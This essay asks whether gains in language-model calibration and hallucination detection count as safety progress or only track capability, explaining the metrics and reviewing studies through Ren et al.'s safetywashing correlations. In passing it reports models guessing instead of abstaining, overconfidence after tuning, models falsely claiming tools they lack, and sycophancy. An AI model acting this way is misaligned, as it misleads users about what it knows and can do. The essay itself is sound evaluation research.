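# Whether calibration and hallucination detection are safety progress or capability progress

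## What is being measured, and what would count as safety progress?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are true. Calibration research tries to make a model's confidence match how often it is right, and hallucination detection research tries to catch false statements that a model presents as fact. Developers often report results from both as safety results. Critics reply that models improve on some of these measures just by getting bigger and learning more, so a company can report safety progress when it has only built its next model.

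OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing that OpenAI published alongside the model, includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 28% for the earlier GPT-4o, and what OpenAI calls the hallucination rate fell from 52% to 19%. The card puts these results in its section on safety evaluations, but it also lists lower hallucination rates among the benefits of scaling up the stage of training in which a model learns from raw text.

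A year later Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a similar claim about calibration. It put three sets of difficult factual questions to its model Claude Mythos Preview and calculated a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Mythos Preview had the highest net scores of the Claude models, which Anthropic took as a sign of better calibration. The result appears in the alignment section of the system card, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The inference is shaky because a model can raise its net score just by learning more facts. If two models each answer all of 100 questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 70 right, their net scores are 0 and 40. We can conclude only that the second model knows more facts, since neither model gave a confidence. A model can also raise its net score by declining questions it would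 have got wrong. That would be some evidence that it judges its own answers well, but the net score alone can't distinguish this from knowing more facts.

### Calibration and calibration error

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with 70% confidence. If seven answers are right, the model is well calibrated on those ten. If only four are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident. A perfectly calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so it gets nine in ten right among answers at 90% and half right among answers at 50%. In practice, ten answers are too few to judge calibration, since a well-calibrated model could easily get five or nine right by luck. The confidence can be a number the model writes out, which researchers call verbalized confidence, or a probability they calculate from the model's internal workings.

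Calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and finds, for each bin, the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$, out of $N$ in all:

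$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\rvert \qquad\qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

In another example with ten answers, the model gives five of them 60% confidence and gets three right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It gives the other five 100% confidence and gets four right, so the gap is 20 points. The ECE is 10 points, but the RMS error is about 14 because squaring gives larger gaps more weight. A model with a 10-point gap in both groups would score 10 on both measures, so RMS is the better choice if a few large errors matter more than many small ones. The Brier score, another common measure, is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, and it combines calibration with accuracy.

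### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model with zero calibration error may be completely unable to tell when it is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a simple example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of its answers right. The model is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy. A user who sees 100 of its answers can work out that about 40 are wrong, but not which ones, because every answer has the same confidence.

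This model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The model that gives 60% to everything scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The ten-answer model above, which gives confidences of 60% and 100%, scores about 0.62.

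A model can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration. Suppose it gives 90% to each of its 60 right answers and 80% to each of its 40 wrong ones. The ECE is 38 points, yet discarding every answer below 85% removes all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. This problem is much easier to fix, because an evaluator who notices the pattern can relabel the numbers without changing the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of several models that make classification-style decisions, reports that temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, repaired the overall calibration of every version it covered of one system. But a relabelling that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, and no relabelling can separate two answers that have the same number.

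Some real systems resemble the model that gives 60% to everything. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes small classifiers for predicting a rare kind of failure involving facts that change over time. Their ECE was below 0.02, which looks excellent, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so the worst did no better than a coin flip. Because the failure was rare, a classifier could get a tiny ECE by giving every question the same low probability, which would not help in deciding which questions to hold back.

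### What a detector is for

A system whose confidence signal discriminates to some extent between right and wrong answers can use it to flag doubtful answers to the user, to make the model abstain (decline to answer or say that it doesn't know), or to trigger a check, such as a web search, a second model or a human reviewer. People call all of this hallucination detection, but the three uses have pretty different downsides.

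Flagging an answer leaves it in place, and the user has to decide whether to trust it. Calibration matters a great deal here because the user will take the confidence score at face value. Even a good score doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. In the audit of decision models, one system got 6 of 819 Portuguese answers wrong when its confidence was 97% or higher, which is a low error rate but could still harm anyone who acted on one of the six.

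Abstention requires only a cutoff, so the exact confidence scores matter less than whether wrong answers fall below it. Any right answers below the cutoff are lost too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it still lost about 28% of its right answers, and that share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The exact figures depend on the confidence scores assumed in the simulations, but losses this large would give a company selling an assistant a reason to let it guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and evaluation across the field reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

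Using a confidence signal to trigger a check is the most forgiving use, since a false alarm wastes some time or money but the user still gets the answer. The timing of the signal matters, though. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after working on a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after, so a system that used the early signal to decide which maths problems to send to a stronger model would have done no better than choosing at random.

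The word "hallucination" is also defined in different ways. In ordinary use it means a false statement presented as fact, which is close to OpenAI's definition. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors, so they exclude a wrong answer that comes with an honest "I'm not sure". On their definition, a developer can reduce hallucinations by changing how a model expresses doubt, without teaching it any new facts. If every wrong answer counts, the same change doesn't reduce hallucinations. Anthropic also includes what it calls input hallucinations, where a model makes things up about its own situation, such as claiming to have a search tool it wasn't given.

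Hallucination rates also depend on which questions are counted. In AA-Omniscience, a widely used test of factual recall, the rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. This choice can change which model looks better. On the natural reading of OpenAI's PersonQA figures, both numbers are shares of all questions, so out of every 100 questions GPT-4o got 52 wrong and left 20 without a definite answer, while GPT-4.5 got 19 wrong and left 3. Counting only the questions each model failed to get right, GPT-4o answered 72% wrongly (52 of 72) and GPT-4.5 answered 86% wrongly (19 of 22). If that reading is correct, GPT-4.5, the bigger model, gave far fewer false answers overall but was, if anything, more inclined to guess when it didn't have the answer. A newer model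 shows a similar pattern. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience and 15th on the part that measures how well a model avoids hallucinating.

### Safer than before, or safer than expected

Models that do well on one test of knowledge or reasoning tend to do well on the others. General capability is the common factor behind those scores, and it's roughly what people mean when they call one model smarter than another. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) study how closely safety tests track that factor. They want what they call differential safety progress, which is an improvement in safety properties beyond what gains in general capability would bring.

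Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which tunes it with human feedback or reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Better calibration might come from a larger base model or from post-training aimed at calibration, but only post-training aimed at calibration looks much like dedicated safety work.

People who call better calibration safety progress may mean that a model is safer than before, or that it is safer than its capability alone would make it. Suppose models at last year's level of capability give wrong answers to 30% of some set of questions, and models at this year's level typically give wrong answers to 20%. If a company's new model gets 20% wrong, it is safer than before by ten points, which benefits anyone who relies on it for medical information. But it is no safer than its capability would predict.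 If it got 12% wrong instead, the extra eight points would be differential safety progress.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people mean that a model is safer than before or safer than its capability would predict. A company that lists fewer hallucinations under safety can usually defend the first claim, at least in that respect. A critic who calls this safetywashing is disputing the second, and both can be right about the same model. Ren and colleagues firmly side with the critic on what researchers should aim for, since they want safety research to improve safety beyond the standard path of development. A hospital deciding whether to use the model has no particular reason to care about that, but a funder deciding whether to fund a calibration project does, because the gain might have arrived without it.

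"Safer than before" can describe one property or the whole model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its "best-aligned" release to date and as saying that it likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. Both can be true, since a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. So even a genuine improvement in hallucination or calibration scores doesn't establish that the model as a whole is less dangerous than the last one.

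GPT-4.5 clearly gave fewer false answers on PersonQA than GPT-4o did, but it is harder to say whether it gave fewer than its capability would predict. Other results in OpenAI's safety section offer a hint. On a difficult set of harmful requests, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers 85% of the time, against 83% for GPT-4o. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), it scored 0.34 against 0.37. These scores hardly changed while accuracy on PersonQA rose by 50 points, as one would expect if knowledge explained the hallucination result and had little to do with the other two. This is only a hint, because OpenAI also used new training techniques on GPT-4.5 and because comparing two models can't show what a typical model of that capability would score.

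## Do larger and more capable models know better what they know?

The idea that larger models are better judges of their own knowledge caught on in 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. The four models shared a design and a training recipe, so they differed mostly in size. Nearly all of the tests used base models, which had not been post-trained.

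The team started with multiple-choice questions, where confidence is easy to measure. Each option has a letter, and the probability the model assigns to the letter B is its confidence in option B. On BIG Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, the largest model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and calibration error fell as models got larger in almost every case.

The model was well calibrated only under fairly favorable conditions. It had to see the lettered options before choosing, and its calibration got worse when it had to write out the whole answer, the usual BIG Bench format. Adding five solved examples to the prompt helped. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model picked the new option less often than it should have. A model can do well on ordinary multiple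 choice by picking the best-looking of four answers, without being very good at judging whether that answer is true.

Calibration is also less closely tied to capability than the comparison across model sizes suggests. Bigger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, but when Kadavath and colleagues compared BIG Bench tasks with each other, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error. If calibration came simply from knowing the answers, models should have been better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate.

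### Asking a model about its own answers

Most questions don't come with lettered options, so the team had the model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked it to choose between (A) True and (B) False. The probability it put on True, called P(True), is its estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, short Python programs and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies a missing word in a passage.

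Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 solved examples it became reasonably well calibrated, and on short answers it improved further when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question. Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Answers with P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than the model's answers overall, and this gap was larger for larger models.

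That growing gap is better evidence of self-knowledge than the multiple-choice result, because bigger models got better at marking their own answers even though those answers were harder to mark. A bigger model's wrong answers are more plausible than a small model's, and models of every size found a small model's answers easier to mark.

The choice of score can hide this. On the programming task, Brier scores did not improve with size, because small models' programs almost never worked and a small model could score very well by marking everything false. Suppose 2% of a small model's programs work and it gives each one a 2% chance. Its Brier score is about 0.02, which is excellent, even though its estimates don't separate the programs that work from those that fail. A larger model that gets half its programs right and gives each one a 50% chance separates them no better or worse, but it scores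 0.25, more than ten times worse.

### Asking whether it knows before it answers

The other measure is P(IK) (for "I know"), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. The team asked each model each trivia question 30 times, counted how often it was right, and trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864, while the smallest models had the highest calibration error.

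Kadavath and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained version on other kinds of task, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together. Neither version was trained on maths word problems. The table gives results for the largest model. A model that answered 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25.

| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
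|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Discrimination partly carried over to new tasks, more so in larger models, but calibration often didn't. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low P(IK), including the many it could answer, and its Brier score was far worse than if it had assigned 50% every time. It was mostly underconfident on the other new tasks too. Someone who deployed such a model on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where a warning matters most, could not rely on its probabilities.

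P(IK) was sensible in other ways. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had not trained the model to take source material into account.

Still, P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question is in general. The team trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Where only model A was right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. Where only B was right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the difference averaged only about six percentage points.

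*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty and scored a confidence estimator that used each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. The estimator's calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. Similarly, a teacher who had never met the students could use the difficulty of exam questions to predict fairly well which ones they would get wrong. Good scores on both measures therefore don't establish that a model is examining its own knowledge, which is what the title of the 2022 paper suggests to most readers.

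### From base models to assistants

The 2022 team also ran a quick test on models tuned with human feedback, the kind people use as assistants. These models looked very poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling largely fixed this, with the same setting working on three different tests, but the team warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

OpenAI found a similar pattern the next year. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration on the same set of exam questions before and after post-training. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy closely, and the post-trained model's didn't. This is only one model on one multiple-choice test, but both versions are the same size, so a lack of scale can't explain why calibration got worse.

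*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, added evidence that larger models are better calibrated. It introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for the models of the time. The researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview than the smaller o1-mini, but all the models overstated their confidence.

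The larger models may have looked better calibrated in OpenAI's results only because they knew more facts, not because they had a better sense of their limits. GPT-4o answered about 38% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o mini about 9%. If both had claimed 90% confidence every time, GPT-4o would have been overconfident by 52 points and GPT-4o mini by 81. Real models vary their stated confidence, so the actual comparison isn't this simple, but greater knowledge alone tends to produce the pattern OpenAI found.

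### Why a small base model can be well calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found no trend with capability. It covered more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models from several open families, with sizes from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The four question sets were SimpleQA, trivia, school maths problems and harder competition-style maths.

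The team, at Apple, measured the model's confidence by asking it each question 50 times, without giving it a list of options or asking how sure it was. They grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

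On this measure nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. The researchers saw no correlation when they plotted calibration error against accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for capability because most developers don't publish their training details.

Their explanation starts from how base models learn. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next and penalises it by the logarithm of that probability, a penalty called log loss. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% on its favourite answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss from splitting its probability this way is

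$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If it lowered its confidence to 60% on those questions, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The model can achieve this reduction in loss without learning any new facts, just by lowering its confidence by the right amount. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training is good at finding reductions this easy, so few should remain in a base model.

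The general version uses a function $\tau$ that says how much to adjust the model at each level of confidence. Write $c(x)$ for the model's confidence on question $x$, and $p(z\mid x)$ for the probability that it answers with the text $z$. The adjusted model is

$$\tilde p(z\mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c(x))} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning}\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

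The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no choice of $\tau$ reduces its loss. They assume, but don't prove, that real training leaves no such reduction available. They think this is plausible because it requires only that the model can't be improved in one simple way, which can be true even of a poor model.

Calibration also requires the model to have some idea of its answer before it begins, because it has to start shifting probability towards or away from Paris with its first word. The team tested this on base models of five sizes, using three styles of answer, by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers a model would give. Calibration was good when the add-on could predict the spread well and poor when it couldn't. The poor cases were mostly ones where the model reasoned at length before answering, along with the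 smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

A model doesn't need to be large to be well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model which ignores everything it has read, and predicts each word by how common it is in general, is fully calibrated but useless. For example, it always assigns "the" a probability of 5%, and the next word is "the" 5% of the time. In real pretrained models, they found that correcting the probabilities for the next word or word fragment reduced log loss by less than 0.34% across 45 models, so there was very little miscalibration for a larger size to remove.

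Nakkiran and colleagues accept the 2022 finding that calibration clearly improved with size, but note that it concerns multiple choice, where the confidence is the probability of a single letter. One possible reason for the difference is that small models cope badly with the format. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration depended on the layout of the options and on whether solved examples were given, and a small model that hardly understands what the letters are for can't put sensible probabilities on them. If this is the reason, part of the 2022 improvement was in the ability to take a multiple-choice test. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

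The 2025 study covers only four sets of questions, and its authors expect a different result on questions built around common misconceptions, where the training text is often wrong. Getting a confidence score also takes 50 answers to each question, which is expensive for a product.

### What tuning and reasoning do to it

The same theory gives no reason to expect calibration once a developer moves beyond predicting text. Suppose again that a model's top answer is right 60% of the time and no other answer is nearly as likely. The model minimises log loss by giving that answer 60% of the time. If it is instead rewarded for each correct answer, it does best by giving that answer every time, because any other is more likely to be wrong. Sampling it 50 times would then produce the same answer 50 times, so its sampled confidence would rise from 60% to 100% even though that answer is no more likely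 to be right.

The experiments mostly supported this. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version tuned only to imitate good example answers were much better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation. This stage trains a model to favour the answers that raters preferred over the ones they rejected. Imitating examples uses log loss, as the original training did, but learning from preferences doesn't. So whether post-training harms calibration depends on what the tuning rewards. The safetywashing study by Ren and colleagues also found a calibration gap between base and chat models.

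Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, also spoiled calibration on the maths problems, even in base models. Before doing the working, a model can't predict its answer, so it can't make the adjustment described above. Surprisingly, the base models were underconfident on the school maths problems, because their most common answer was almost always right but many of their individual attempts reached a different one. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts agree, the model's confidence is 60%. If the most common answer is right on nearly every such question, the model is underconfident by almost 40 points. The same base models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when asked to answer straight away.

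Reasoning makes models better at maths, so here a gain in capability came with a loss in calibration. Under the theory, a tuned model that reasons can still be calibrated, and a developer could train for it. But today's leading assistants have gone through reinforcement learning and reason before answering, so they shouldn't be expected to have inherited good calibration from the base model.

### Calibration over long stretches of text

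Researchers also use "calibration" for a property of generated text that has little to do with whether an answer is right. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare how surprising a model finds its own writing, on average, with how surprising it finds human writing:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model text}}\bigl[-\log p(\text{text})\bigr]}_{\text{entropy}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\bigl[-\log p(\text{text})\bigr]}_{\text{log loss}}$$

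The two should be equal. If the entropy is too high, the model's writing becomes incoherent, and if it is too low, the writing becomes repetitive. Base models start out fine, but their entropy climbs as they write. A model occasionally picks an odd word and then has to continue from it, so the oddities build up. This is compatible with the good next-word calibration that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, because they tested models on existing text rather than on long passages the models had written themselves.

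Cao and colleagues asked whether scale would fix the problem. In a simplified setting, they assumed that a model goes astray whenever it writes a word it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, and the model trains on $m$ words, then the chance of going astray at each step falls in proportion to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

In ordinary prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent on the amount of data $m$ is close to zero and extra data hardly helps, because there are always more rare words. For a set of stories with $\alpha$ of about 1.11, the exponent is about −0.10, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about ten billion times as much data. For computer code, $\alpha$ was about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so the same cut takes about a thousand times as much.

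They then measured the error in four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The fitted exponents were around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, close to what the simple setting gives. On prose, newer families had an exponent of about −0.13 and older ones roughly zero, a difference the researchers suspect comes from developers' changes to the training data. Even at −0.13, a tenfold reduction in error would take about 50 million times the scale. Tuning models to follow instructions lowered their entropy, leaving the largest ones with too little.

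These exponents are a reason not to treat "calibration improves with scale" as a general law, because the improvement on prose is too slow to matter here. They don't predict how calibration will change for answers to short questions, where base models are already well calibrated.

### Comparing models that get the same questions right

If accuracy can make a larger model look better calibrated, the obvious remedy is to compare models at equal accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) did this with three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). The confidence scores came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate whether its answer is right.

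On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of science and maths questions, the larger models looked better. With a probe that read the model's state before it answered, the Brier score fell from 0.552 for Llama to 0.453 for Gemma and 0.219 for Phi-4. But accuracy also rose with size, from 37% to 53% to 68%. The team then kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), so that every model had an accuracy of 54%. On these questions, the Brier score got worse with each step up in size.

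The reversal suggests that the larger models' advantage on the full set came mostly from knowing more. It is much weaker evidence that size itself makes calibration worse, because there are only three models, each from a different developer, and the effect of size can't be separated from their other differences. The researchers also acknowledge that the filter leaves the extreme cases, questions that are either easy or hard for all the models.

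The probes' training further complicates the comparison. The team trained them on easy questions that the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, to imitate a future in which nobody can find hard enough training questions. Probes trained this way learn to give high probabilities to almost everything. On the filtered set, a probe that gave 95% to every question would have a Brier score of about 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% to every question. When the researchers trained the probes on weakened copies of the models, so that the training data included more failures, scores stayed fairly stable across the three sizes. So the comparison may reflect the effect of easy training questions on the probes more than the effect of model size.

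### How much depends on the method

The studies so far got their confidence scores in very different ways. Xia and colleagues compared ten such methods on 11 models, almost all post-trained, using four sets of factual questions. They focused on three new measures: whether confidence stays the same when the instructions change slightly, whether it stays the same for answers with the same meaning, and whether it changes when the meaning of the answer changes. All three improved mildly with model size, but the trend was often inconsistent across methods and models.

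On the usual measures (calibration error, Brier score and AUROC), they mostly confirm earlier findings that models improve with scale, but the gains are weaker. They suggest that earlier studies saw stronger trends because they often looked at only one or two methods, such as the probability of the answer's text or the confidence a model states in words.

The choice of method made a large difference. On PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, the same models had an average calibration error of 0.61 when they stated their confidence in words, 0.33 with P(True) and 0.08 with a version of P(IK). On SciQ, a set of science questions, the errors were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.06 respectively. A claim that one model is better calibrated than another therefore means little unless the method and the questions are given, and a developer could get a large improvement on PopQA by changing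 only the method.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 expert-level questions and asked each model to state its confidence in each answer. The models of early 2025 mostly got fewer than one in ten right, and their RMS calibration errors were above 70% because they gave wrong answers with high confidence.

According to Hager and colleagues, the best models' accuracy rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the exam's release. That alone should greatly reduce calibration error. A model that claims 100% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 95 points when it gets 5% of the questions right, and 40 points when it gets 60% right. Its error more than halves even though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

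A fair reading of scores on this exam would therefore compare each model's calibration error with that of an always-certain model of the same accuracy. A model that gets 60% right with an error of 35 points has barely improved on the 40 points it would get by always being certain. A model that gets 20% right with the same error has cut its overconfidence a great deal, since always being certain would give it an error of 80 points. A ranking by calibration error alone would place the two models equally.

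### Which kinds of calibration improve with scale

The strongest evidence that size helps base models comes from multiple-choice questions and from P(True), a task in which models judge whether their own answers are correct. The P(True) result deserves more weight because it held even though larger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Confidence measured by repeated sampling was already well calibrated in the smallest base models when they answered directly, so there was little room for improvement with scale. Base models drift over long stretches of prose, and increasing their size reduces the drift far too slowly to fix it.

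The pattern is much less clear for assistants. Larger ones often score better on calibration, but some of that gain comes from higher accuracy, and no study here cleanly separates the two. The training objective seems to matter at least as much as size. In the one model family where Nakkiran and colleagues compared the training stages, calibration stayed fairly good after tuning by imitation but got worse after tuning on preferences, although the number of parameters stayed the same.

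Post-training can leave a model less well calibrated than its base model, and nothing in these results suggests that making the model bigger would reliably fix this. That makes it hard to dismiss all calibration work as a by-product of scale, and a developer who wants a calibrated assistant probably has to work on calibration separately. But a developer who cites a lower calibration error as proof of that work has to show that the error didn't fall just because the model answered more questions correctly.

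## How do researchers test whether a safety benchmark measures capability?

A model may score better on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable. To check for this, Ren and colleagues rank a few dozen models by general capability, rank them again by their scores on the benchmark, and see how closely the two rankings agree. If the most capable models nearly always get the best safety scores, the benchmark probably measures capability.

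Nine of the study's twelve authors belong to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the paper appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The team wanted to replace verbal argument with measurement. For most areas of safety research, they listed plausible reasons for and against working on the area, labelled them all "dubious", and then calculated the correlations.

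### Turning twelve tests into one capability score

The calculation starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues made one table for 26 post-trained chat models and another for 27 base models. The twelve benchmarks include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school maths problems) and several tests of common sense.

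Raw scores can't be combined directly into one ranking, because 60% might be excellent on one test and poor on another. The team therefore normalised each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A normalised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model on that test.

The next step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out as much as possible. Suppose three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on one test, and 70%, 80% and 90% on another. After normalising, both columns become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The best weights are equal, about 0.71 each, and the weighted sums are −1.73, 0 and 1.73. One number per model keeps all the information here because the two tests are perfectly correlated. Real tests are only partly correlated, so some information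 is lost.

In general, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j\,\frac{B_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's result on benchmark $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that benchmark's average and standard deviation, and the $w_j$ are the weights. The weighted sum is called the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

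Those percentages sound like strong evidence for a general factor, but they mostly restate how well the tests agree. If every pair among $b$ tests had the same correlation $r$, the first component would account for a share of

$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}.$$

Among chat models, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. For 12 tests with that correlation, the formula gives 70%, almost exactly what the team found. For 12 unrelated tests, it would give about 8%.

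The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored lowest at −7.56. The score reflects more than size, since Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, nearly the same as the older Llama-2 70B at 1.21, with almost nine times fewer parameters.

### Comparing the two rankings

To compare the capability score with a safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and looks only at the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and $n$ models have no ties, then

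$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Ren and colleagues write these as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. They also flip scores where necessary so that higher always means safer, for example by counting failed jailbreak attacks instead of successful ones.

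The team judges whether a correlation is high mainly by comparing it with 67.5%, the average among the capability benchmarks. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with the capability score measures capability about as much as MMLU or GSM8K does. The team also cites the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams built to measure the same thing. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

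As a second check, the researchers repeated the comparison using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. Where no published figure existed, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This check doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks, but it adds limited evidence because compute and capability had a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

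### What they found

The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
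| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks found by automated search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
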